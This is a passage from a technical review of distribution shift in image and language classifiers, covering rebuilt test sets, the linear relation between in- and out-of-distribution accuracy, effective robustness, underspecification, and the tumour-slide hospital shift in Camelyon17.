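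An attack that lowers two features by the same amount weakens the less clear one proportionally more. Suppose the core feature averages 2 for one label and the spurious feature averages 1, and the attacker lowers both by 0.5. The core feature loses a quarter of its strength and the spurious feature loses half, so the classifier shifts its weight towards the core feature. If the spurious feature is the stronger one, the classifier shifts its weight towards that feature instead. The same mechanism underlies Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, in which adversarial training keeps the strong feature and discards the weak ones, but here the strong feature may be spurious.

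Wang, Pan and Wang confirmed their predictions on synthetic data with only two features, including in runs where the attack adapted at every step of training. They did not test photographs, because nobody has a good way to measure how clearly the features of real images separate the classes. Until such a measure exists, a developer cannot tell from robust accuracy alone whether an adversarially trained classifier will do better or worse at a new location, and has to test it on pictures from there.

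## New test sets on which more accurate classifiers also did better

Classifiers that are more accurate on the original test images are usually also more accurate on newly collected photographs, although nearly all of them score lower there. Researchers first saw this clearly when they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers later found the same pattern on satellite images and under several other distribution shifts, but not under every shift they tested.

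### Rebuilding two old test sets

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years improving classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, always measuring progress on the same test images. According to *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), CIFAR-10 was the second most common dataset at NIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference. Many people suspected adaptive overfitting, which happens when developers keep whichever settings score best on one test set and end up with models that suit those images but do no better on others.

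In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For the new CIFAR-10 test set, called CIFAR-10.1, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection the originals came from and matched the mix of keywords within each class. Paid students had labelled the original images, and two graduate students among the authors labelled the new ones.

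For ImageNet, the researchers collected photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr that were uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk looked at 48 photographs at a time and selected those that showed a named object. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. To form the new test set, ImageNet-V2, the researchers then chose 10,000 photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

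| Benchmark | Classifier | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, new images | Rank, original images | Rank, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
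| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. By another common measure, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's top five, the loss on ImageNet cancelled about five years of progress. Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed, and straight lines summarised the results well:

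CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%,

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

Recht and colleagues also tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. It fell almost exactly on the line for the other models, so its resistance to small pixel changes gave it no extra accuracy on the new photographs.

### Why the ranking told against overfitting

Adaptive overfitting could not explain the drop, because the slope of the line was above 1 on both benchmarks. Developers had tuned later models on the same test images for longer, so overfitting should have hurt those models most. Gains on the old images would then have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new ones, and the slope would have been below 1. Chance could not explain the drop either, since the sampling error with 10,000 test images is only about one point.

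This test would not detect overfitting if tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, because the ranking and the slope would be the same. To rule this out, researchers would need old images from exactly the same source that nobody had used.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and showed how easily the choice of photographs can change a test set's difficulty. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on a set limited to photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points above it on a set of the ten most frequently selected photographs in each class. All three new sets had correct labels, but average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. People had little extra trouble with the new CIFAR-10 images, so "harder" here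 means harder for the classifiers.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the accuracy drop on the new ImageNet test set to random error in the selection frequencies. With about ten workers rating each photograph, some poor photographs get a high selection frequency by luck and would probably get a lower one if rated again. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their photographs, so the Flickr pool contained more poor ones, and a high selection frequency there was more often due to luck.

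Engstrom and colleagues showed every photograph to 40 new workers and found average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, compared with the 71% and 73% that Recht and colleagues had measured. After correcting for the error, they estimated that 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Less of the drop could therefore come from the uniform kind of overfitting. The drop on ImageNet-V2 also overstates how much accuracy classifiers lose on comparable photographs, but this doesn't affect the comparison between models, since all of them were tested on the same images.

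### Probit scaling

A straight line cannot relate the two accuracies over their whole range. The CIFAR-10 formula predicts a negative accuracy on the new images for any model that scores below 43% on the old ones, although random guessing among ten classes gets 10%. Researchers therefore rescale both accuracies with the probit function before they fit a line. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a share into the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. It turns 50% into 0, about 84% into 1 and about 98% into 2, so it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.

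Take an illustrative line with slope 1 and intercept −0.3:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − 0.3.

For a model with 90% ID accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28. Subtracting 0.3 gives 0.98, and Φ(0.98) is about 84%. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the same steps give 1.64, then 1.34, then about 91%. Both models lie on the same line, but the drop from ID to OOD accuracy is about six points for the first and four for the second. Five more points of ID accuracy therefore come with about seven more points of OOD accuracy.

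The two rebuilt test sets come close to this pattern. On the probit scale, the gap between old and new accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 0.45 for both the best network and the random-features classifier at the bottom of the table. On ImageNet it is 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for the best network. When accuracies are near 100%, a constant probit gap produces a steep slope in percentage points, such as the 1.69 on CIFAR-10. The growing advantage that Recht and colleagues reported for newer models therefore disappears on the probit scale. Progress on the old images still carried over almost fully to the new ones, which is hard to reconcile with serious overfitting.

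### The same pattern on other shifts

Miller and colleagues tested how widely the pattern holds, using more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations of those models and their intermediate versions. For each pair of data sources, they trained many models on one source, measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from that source and on data from the other, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on probit scales. The models ranged from recent neural networks to nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training example.

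R² measures how well the line fits. It is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so if R² were 1, every model would lie exactly on the line.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, another benchmark | 0.995 | 456 |
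| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Computer-rendered objects | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera-trap photographs, models first trained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
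| Camera-trap photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Most of these fits are extremely close, including the one for satellite images, where the shift was natural rather than designed. The relationship was much looser for camera-trap images, another natural shift, and results on tumour slides from a new hospital did not follow a precise line.

Miller and colleagues then varied one aspect of training at a time on CIFAR-10. They changed the size of the models and the settings of the training method, tested each network after every pass through the training data, and trained others on random samples of 1% to 80% of the images. ID accuracy varied widely, but the models stayed on the original line with an R² of 0.99, so a larger model, longer training or more data of the same kind only moved a model along it. Training on a different kind of data sometimes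 lifted models above the line, as with some models first trained on a broader dataset.

### Effective robustness

Since higher ID accuracy usually comes with higher OOD accuracy, a rise in OOD accuracy does not show that a new method has made a model robust in its own right. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)),

where β is the OOD accuracy that the line for ordinary models predicts from a model's ID accuracy. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

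Their hypothetical models, one falling from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%, look different by this measure. If the illustrative line above describes the shift, it predicts about 71% for the less accurate model and about 84% for the more accurate one, so their effective robustness is about +4 and −8 points respectively.

A method can also raise effective robustness while making a model worse, if ID accuracy falls far enough. So they also measured relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that the method causes. A useful method should raise both effective and relative robustness.

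Their collection included 86 ImageNet models whose developers had tried to make them robust, for example by adversarial training or by distorting the training images. On new photographs these methods gave little or no effective robustness. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data. One trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points on ImageNet-V2, and a group trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. These gains were small compared with the extra data, and inconsistent. Of two models trained on the same 300 million images, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2.

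The variety of the training data may matter more than the amount. When Taori and colleagues trained models on smaller fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second, accuracy fell with each cut but effective robustness did not change. Removing whole classes did not change effective robustness either. But both experiments made ImageNet smaller, so they did not test the effect of adding images from new sources.

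Gains were larger on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Some models trained on more data gained up to 29.1 points of effective robustness. Combining two methods that distort the training images added 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model gained 22.7 points, and its OOD accuracy was 5.7 points higher than without that training. A method that doesn't help on new photographs can still help on paintings, so effective robustness has to be stated for a particular shift.

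Conclusions can also depend on how researchers correct for ID accuracy. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) examines image models that learned by imitating another model. When it measures robustness as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, robustness rises with training (correlation +0.98). When it measures distance from a probit line, the correlation is −0.56 in the version that fits the line to all 24 final models. OOD accuracy did rise during training, but by less than the line predicted from the rise in ID accuracy. Those 24 models' ID accuracies ranged only from 82.5% to 89.3%, which is narrow for fitting a line.

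### Why the models fall on a line

The mathematical bounds on distribution shift are too loose to explain the line. Recht and colleagues offered a simple model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill, s. The chance of a right answer is Φ(s − difficulty). If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

On the probit scale, accuracy on any test set is then a linear function of skill, so accuracies on two test sets are linearly related. If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, the slope is 1. With σ² = 3, for example, images that are harder by 0.6 give an intercept of −0.6/√4 = −0.3, as in the illustrative line. Recht and colleagues did not present this as the true explanation. Its main assumption is that the same images are hard for all classifiers.

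Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, checked a version of that assumption. For each pair of 66 ImageNet models, they measured the share of images that the less accurate model got right and the more accurate one got wrong. If a model with 60% accuracy and one with 80% made their mistakes independently, this share would be 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. For the real models it was less than 9% in every pair, and less than 5% in about three-quarters of pairs. The more accurate models mostly got right the images that the less accurate ones did, plus some others.

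To see how this leads to a line, suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each correctly classifies every image that the less accurate models do. The images they classify correctly then fall into three groups: 60% of the test set that all three models get right, 10% that only the better two get right, and 10% that only the best gets right. In a new test set, these groups might make up 50%, 9% and 11% of the images, so the models' accuracies would be 50%, 59% and 70%. If the new accuracies are plotted against the old ones, the middle model is only one point below the straight line between the other two.

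The shift must also be limited. If the bands became 50%, 40% and 0%, the accuracies would be 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model would be 20 points off the line. Mania and Sra estimated how much the frequencies of the relevant groups of images changed between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. They proved that, for a change of that size, the middle model can be at most 5.5 points off the line if the models are perfectly ordered. If the models made their mistakes independently, it could be more than 16 points off.

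This explains a rough line better than it explains the nearly perfect one that researchers observed. No ImageNet model was more than about one point from the probit line, which is much closer than the proof requires. Mania and Sra also did not explain why the models make such similar mistakes, which could be due to shared training data, similar designs or something else. Their account suggests that, to leave the line, a model would have to classify a different set of images correctly than earlier models did. They guessed that this was why CLIP was above the line on ImageNet-V2.

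Miller and colleagues approached the question through the geometry of the data. In their model, inputs with label +1 follow a normal distribution around a centre μ, inputs with label −1 follow one around −μ, and both have standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weights θ have length 1 then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). The shift multiplies the centre by α, adds a step of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the standard deviation by γ. It follows that

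Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ.

With many features, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen without knowledge of it. The last term is therefore close to zero, and all linear classifiers fall near one line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy has about 82% OOD accuracy, and one with 95% has about 88%. This line always passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, so the model can explain a slope but not the constant gap on CIFAR-10.1.

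The model is more useful for showing when the linear trend fails. The trend can fail if the shift changes the covariance of the data, which describes how much the features vary and which of them vary together. Suppose one classifier uses a feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another uses a feature with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. Both have an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84%. If random noise with standard deviation 1 is added to both features, accuracy falls to 76% for the first classifier and 54% for the second. If the noise added to each feature instead has the same standard deviation as that feature, both accuracies fall to 76%.

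Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. R² was only 0.44 when they added equal, independent noise to every pixel, but 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs. This is good evidence that covariance matters, though it explains only one kind of exception.

The linear trend can also break if someone chooses the new test images with knowledge of the models. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified, and the trend bends at that network's accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that less accurate models scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models, each further percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

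### Prediction and cause

A developer can use the line to predict OOD accuracy, but only for a shift that somebody has already measured. For example, a developer who has tested several models on labelled satellite images from later years can fit a line to the results, then use another model's ID accuracy to estimate its accuracy on those images, provided it is the same kind of model. For a new kind of shift, nobody knows in advance whether there is a line, or what its slope and intercept would be.

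The line also doesn't show that accuracy causes robustness. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, certain changes, such as training on more images, raised both ID and OOD accuracy on these shifts. Both gains could have a common cause, such as learning to recognise a cow by its shape rather than by the pasture. Some critics argue that the usual benchmarks are too mild to lower the scores of models that rely on the pasture. Miller and colleagues left open whether raising ID accuracy is the only, or even the best, way to raise OOD accuracy.

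### Tests from 2025

A similar regularity appears in language models. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 saved versions of such models from different stages of training. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability. The loss on one set of texts or questions, L_y, followed from the loss on another, L_x, through a curve:

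L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y,

where E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the same data can reach, and K and κ are fitted numbers. Changing a model's size or the settings of its training had little or no effect on the curve, and even a very different design moved it only slightly. Changing the training data moved it substantially. This matches the findings for images, but a predictable loss does not ensure useful accuracy. One model followed the curve on a set of science questions even though it never did better than chance on them.

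In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 image classifiers on images altered by an image generator. They used 14 kinds of change, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style, each at five increasing strengths. Larger models usually lost less accuracy. For one family of models, DeiT3, they then removed the part of out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy that in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicted. The remaining correlation between model size and OOD accuracy was −0.358. They concluded that higher ID accuracy explained the larger models' gains, and that the extra parameters did not add further robustness.

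However, the DeiT3 family has only five sizes, and some other results fit this explanation less well. All five models scored 91% or 92% on unchanged generated images, but at the strongest level of shift, accuracy rose steadily with size, from 77% for the smallest model to 81% for the largest. Accuracy on the unchanged images therefore cannot explain the gain, even if accuracy on another ID test can. Rankings also depended on the strength of the shift. One model lost less accuracy than the others when the painting style was weak, but more when it was strong.

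The clearest challenge to the pattern is *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025). It compared 3,000 designs of vision transformer, a common type of image network, on eight shifted versions of ImageNet. ID accuracy only weakly predicted how the designs ranked on most of the shifted sets, and the correlation was strongest on the set with the mildest changes. On average, the designs' ID accuracies spanned 1.39 points and their OOD accuracies spanned 3.80 points, with the largest OOD range reaching 11.85 points.

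Part of the disagreement comes from the narrow range of ID accuracy. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested ranged from 21% to 83%, so a one-point deviation from the line hardly affected the overall fit. Among designs that differ by about one point in ID accuracy, the same deviation can reverse the ranking. But random deviations of that size cannot produce a spread of almost 12 points in OOD accuracy. A very steep line could, as on ImageNet-A, but then the designs with higher ID accuracy would still have generally done better under shift. Ho and colleagues found that OOD accuracy depended partly on the network's width. Wider designs, which use more numbers to represent each patch of an image, generally did better on the shifted images. They also found that the designs with the best ID accuracy for their size were often not the best under shift, so a developer choosing between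 models with nearly equal ID accuracy needs to test them on shifted data too.

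## Tumour slides from a hospital the classifier never saw

Classifiers that detect tumours in tissue slides can have almost the same accuracy on slides from the hospitals they were trained on, yet differ by tens of percentage points at a new hospital. The linear trend seen on the rebuilt test sets largely disappears on these slides. Within single networks, researchers even found that accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the training hospitals rose.

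### Five hospitals

The slides come from Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a test of distribution shift. The test uses 50 slides on which pathologists had marked the tumours, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands, cut into about 450,000 patches of 96 by 96 pixels. A patch is labelled "yes" if its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour tissue and "no" otherwise. Half the patches have each label, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

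Three hospitals supply the training data, and ID accuracy is measured on other patches from the same 30 slides. A fourth hospital supplies data for checking models during development, and a fifth supplies the test data. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive. All five hospitals use the same stain, but according to *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025), small differences in the stain and the staining procedure slightly change the colour.

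Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 network ten times by ERM, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Average accuracy was 93.2% on ID patches, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The standard deviation between runs at the fifth hospital was 6.4 points, so two runs typically differed by about seven points. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a similar result from a more recent run, with 96.6% on ID patches and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two new hospitals.

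When Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data, average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so harder patches can't be the whole reason for the classifier's lower accuracy there.

Miller and colleagues trained a wider range of models on Camelyon17. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained wide when they averaged each model over ten runs, so the random seed was not the only cause. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. Strongly distorting the training images narrowed the spread but did not eliminate it.

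### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) attributes this kind of spread to underspecification. Many models can satisfy the training objective with nearly equal ID accuracy but behave differently on other distributions, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets. On Camelyon17, for example, two networks that are indistinguishable by ID accuracy might rely on different features, one more on the shapes of cells and the other more on colours that indicate tumours only under the training hospitals' staining.

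Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. This growth rate can be estimated from early case counts, but β and D can't be estimated separately. The rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. In the standard epidemic model, however, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and under 5% with the second. A program that fits only the early cases can return either pair, depending on where its search starts.

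D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in large systems. They retrained each system several times, changing only the seed or another minor detail. After checking that the copies had nearly the same ID accuracy, they compared them on a different kind of data.

One system detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies, trained with different random seeds, varied more in how well they ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones on pictures from a new type of camera than on pictures from the cameras used in training. The new camera's test set had only 287 pictures, against 3,712 in the standard one, but the smaller sample did not easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. The seed therefore affected how far a doctor could trust the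 system's stated confidence on the new camera, and tests on the familiar cameras would not have revealed this.

The researchers also tested two image classifiers, a standard one and a larger one first trained on 300 million images. In-distribution accuracy on ImageNet was 75.9% for the standard model and 86.2% for the larger one, and varied by only about 0.1 points between copies of each trained with different random seeds. The larger model was much more robust on average. On heavily pixelated images, its average accuracy was 55.5%, against 19.7% for the standard model, and the standard deviation between copies fell from 2.4 points to 0.8. But its robustness still depended on the seed, and on images with altered contrast the standard deviation rose from 0.8 points to 1.9.

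A third system predicts kidney injury from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between copies of the model, so the copies had partly relied on when and how staff ordered tests. The developers could have prevented the reliance on time of day without losing accuracy, because a model trained without it did just as well on ID data.

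### One hundred copies of BERT

Language models trained on identical data can differ even more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. All 100 copies had ID accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%.

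McCoy and colleagues then used a test that penalises the common shortcut of answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. For example, if a doctor visited a lawyer, it does not follow that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on questions like this ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, whereas guessing would have scored 50%.

For some kinds of question, the seed did not matter. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", but none of the 100 copies scored above 4% on such questions. Underspecification explains failures that differ between copies, but this failure was nearly the same in all of them, so retraining with another seed would not have helped.

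Choosing the copy with the best ID accuracy would not have helped much either. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT model and found a rank correlation of only 0.07 between ID accuracy and accuracy on the shortcut test. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the original 100 copies that used grammar and those that used the shortcut were in separate low-loss regions, so the two groups had found distinct solutions to the same training task.

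Small differences in ID accuracy between copies may also be due to chance. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers fine-tuned a smaller and a larger BERT model 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the smaller model's error between copies was 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on unlimited data from the same source. The 15% of copies with the best validation scores beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set. For the larger model, the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 on unlimited data, so most of the differences between its copies were real.

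### An inverse relation within each network

Under pure underspecification, ID accuracy doesn't predict which model will do best elsewhere. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that on Camelyon17, models with higher ID accuracy can even do worse elsewhere.

Teney and colleagues started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds. The earlier layers convert a patch into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer weighs these features to classify the patch. Teney and colleagues froze the earlier layers and retrained the last one from random weights, using ten seeds per network and stopping after one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). This produced 1,000 classifiers (10 networks × 10 seeds × 10 stopping points).

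They then repeated the retraining with a method that pushes classifiers to use different features. It trains 24 last layers at once on the same frozen network and minimises

classification loss + λ · Σ over images Σ over pairs i < j of ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h).

Here h is the list of features for an image, and gᵢ(h) is the highest score that layer i gives to any answer. The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) shows how much each feature affects that score. Suppose there are two features. If two layers both depend on only the first, their gradients might both be (1, 0), and the product is 1. If each layer depends on a different feature, the gradients might be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the product is 0. The penalty, which has a weight λ of 10, therefore favours layers that depend on different features. This method produced 24,000 more classifiers.

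In nearly all of the ten networks, longer ordinary training of the last layer slightly raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. The seed of the last layer made little difference. These classifiers had such similar ID accuracies that the trend was sometimes visible only in enlarged plots. The classifiers from the second method covered a much wider range of ID accuracies and made the pattern clearer. As ID accuracy increased, OOD accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. This shape was not clear in every network, because even the second method left gaps in the range.

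Earlier researchers missed the decline partly because they plotted different networks together. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness on any dataset. Teney and colleagues reproduced its result for Camelyon17 by plotting only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy.

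Two invented networks illustrate how this happens. Between the first and tenth epochs, network A's ID accuracy rises from 97.0% to 97.4% while its OOD accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. Network B's ID accuracy rises from 97.1% to 97.5% while its OOD accuracy falls from 66% to 62%. A researcher who plots only the tenth epoch will see the 14-point OOD difference between the networks but miss the four-point fall within each. Discarding models with lower ID accuracy has a similar effect, because it removes the models that might have done better on OOD data.

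Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets, using ordinary training and several common variations but not the method with 24 last layers. They recorded accuracy after every epoch for ten seeds and found some inverse relation on four of the five:

- The trade-off was clear for abstracts of research papers, which models had to sort into 172 subjects, with the training and test papers from different periods.
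- It was also clear for birds on land or water backgrounds, where the dataset's creators had reversed the link between bird and background in the test images.
- For toxic online comments, it was minimal when only the last layer was trained on top of a frozen network but more pronounced when training changed the whole network.
- For yearbook portraits from different periods, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

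The exception was predicting from hospital records whether a patient would soon be readmitted, where the two accuracies mostly rose together. For birds and comments, the OOD score was accuracy on the worst-performing group, so part of that trade-off is between the average case and a small group rather than between different sources of data.

### When the training objective favours the wrong model

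Teney and colleagues attribute the inverse relation to a misspecified objective, meaning that the best model on ID data is not the best on OOD data. Suppose a classifier must answer yes or no using two features. The core feature is right 80% of the time everywhere. The spurious feature is right 90% of the time in the training data but only 40% elsewhere. If the two features make their mistakes independently, the cases divide as follows.

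| Which features are right | Training source | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 32% |
| Only the core feature | 8% | 48% |
| Only the spurious feature | 18% | 8% |
| Neither | 2% | 12% |

The classifier has to choose only when the features disagree. In the training data, the spurious feature is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, so ERM follows it every time. The resulting model has 90% ID accuracy and 40% OOD accuracy, while a model that follows the core feature has 80% on both. If a model follows the core feature in a share q of the disagreements, then

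ID accuracy = 90% − 10% × q,

OOD accuracy = 40% + 40% × q.

Giving up one point of ID accuracy gains four points of OOD accuracy. More data from the training source would not help, because it would only strengthen the evidence ERM uses to favour the spurious feature, which predicts the label better there. If the core feature were also right 90% of the time everywhere, a model could use either feature and reach 90% ID accuracy. Its OOD accuracy would be 90% if it happened to learn the core feature and 40% if it happened to learn the spurious one, and the problem would be underspecification.

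D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information the doctor had but the photograph lacks, so the most accurate model on such photographs would have to use them. The marks would be missing if a patient used the classifier before seeing a doctor.

The shift also has to be large enough for relying on the spurious feature to do harm. If that feature were right 85% of the time elsewhere, the model that follows it would still beat the one that follows the core feature. Teney and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression. Adding a spurious feature always lowers ID error, and it raises OOD error if the noise in that feature changes enough between the two sources. In the earlier regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, suppose the noise in the spurious feature X₂ has variance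 v elsewhere instead of 1. The fitted model's error is then (10 + 100v)/121, while the error from using X₁ alone stays at 10, so the fitted model remains better until v exceeds 12.

### Five patterns

Teney and colleagues list five patterns that can appear when researchers plot many models' OOD accuracy against their ID accuracy. The first four come from Wenzel and colleagues.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What it implies |
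|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy | Mild shift | Improving ID accuracy also improves OOD accuracy |
| Vertical line: similar ID accuracy, varied OOD accuracy | Underspecification | The developer needs extra information about the task to choose between models |
| Horizontal line at low OOD accuracy | Severe shift | Little of what the models learned carries over, so the task needs much tighter constraints |
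| No clear trend, with both accuracies varied | Underspecification, often on a task that is hard to learn | As for the vertical line, but training also often ends in models with poor ID accuracy |
| OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises | Misspecified objective | The best OOD model has lower ID accuracy |

They suggest that small shifts typically produce the rising line and extreme shifts the low horizontal line, with the other patterns in between, but they call this ordering informal. The size of a shift is also hard to judge by eye, as in Camelyon17, where the differences in colour look slight to people. The pattern also depends on which models the researcher plots. The same retrained classifiers form a vertical line or several falling ones, depending on whether the plot mixes networks and which epochs it includes.

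### How large the trade-off is

Koh and colleagues chose the training settings and stopping point for their Camelyon17 models in two ways. When they selected for accuracy on ID patches, the models averaged 98.7% ID accuracy and 65.8% at the test hospital. Selecting for accuracy at the fourth hospital instead gave averages of 93.2% and 70.3%, so ID accuracy was 5.5 points lower and OOD accuracy was 4.5 points higher. With ten runs for each method, the standard error of the OOD gain is about 2.5 points, so the gain could be partly luck.

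On four other datasets with scores out of 100, including satellite images and camera-trap photographs, the same change lowered ID scores by at most 0.6 points and raised OOD scores by at most 1.2 points. On Camelyon17, the gain was smaller than the typical difference between two runs with different seeds, and much smaller than the 12-point gain from adding one labelled slide from the test hospital.

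The trade-off may also be less of a conflict between hospitals than the ID score suggests. The ID patches come from the same slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap, so a network could raise its ID accuracy by memorising details of those 30 slides that would not help even on a new slide from the same hospital. Testing on new slides from the three training hospitals would separate the effect of memorising slides from the effect of changing hospitals, but the dataset does not include such a test.

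### Choosing a model without labels from the new hospital

A developer with no labelled slides from the new hospital cannot tell whether a network has passed its peak in OOD accuracy, because ID accuracy rises both before and after it. Always stopping training early would help on some datasets and hurt on others. On the hospital readmission records, for example, models with higher ID accuracy were mostly more accurate on later records too. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking accuracy on several sources of data, but acknowledge that no method reliably identifies models with high OOD accuracy.

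Using labelled patches from one new hospital to choose a method can also lead a developer to pick one that does worse at another. Koh and colleagues tried CORAL, a method that encourages a network to represent patches from different hospitals in similar ways. Compared with ERM, CORAL raised average accuracy from 93.2% to 95.4% on ID patches and from 84.9% to 86.2% at the fourth hospital, but lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 59.5% at the fifth.

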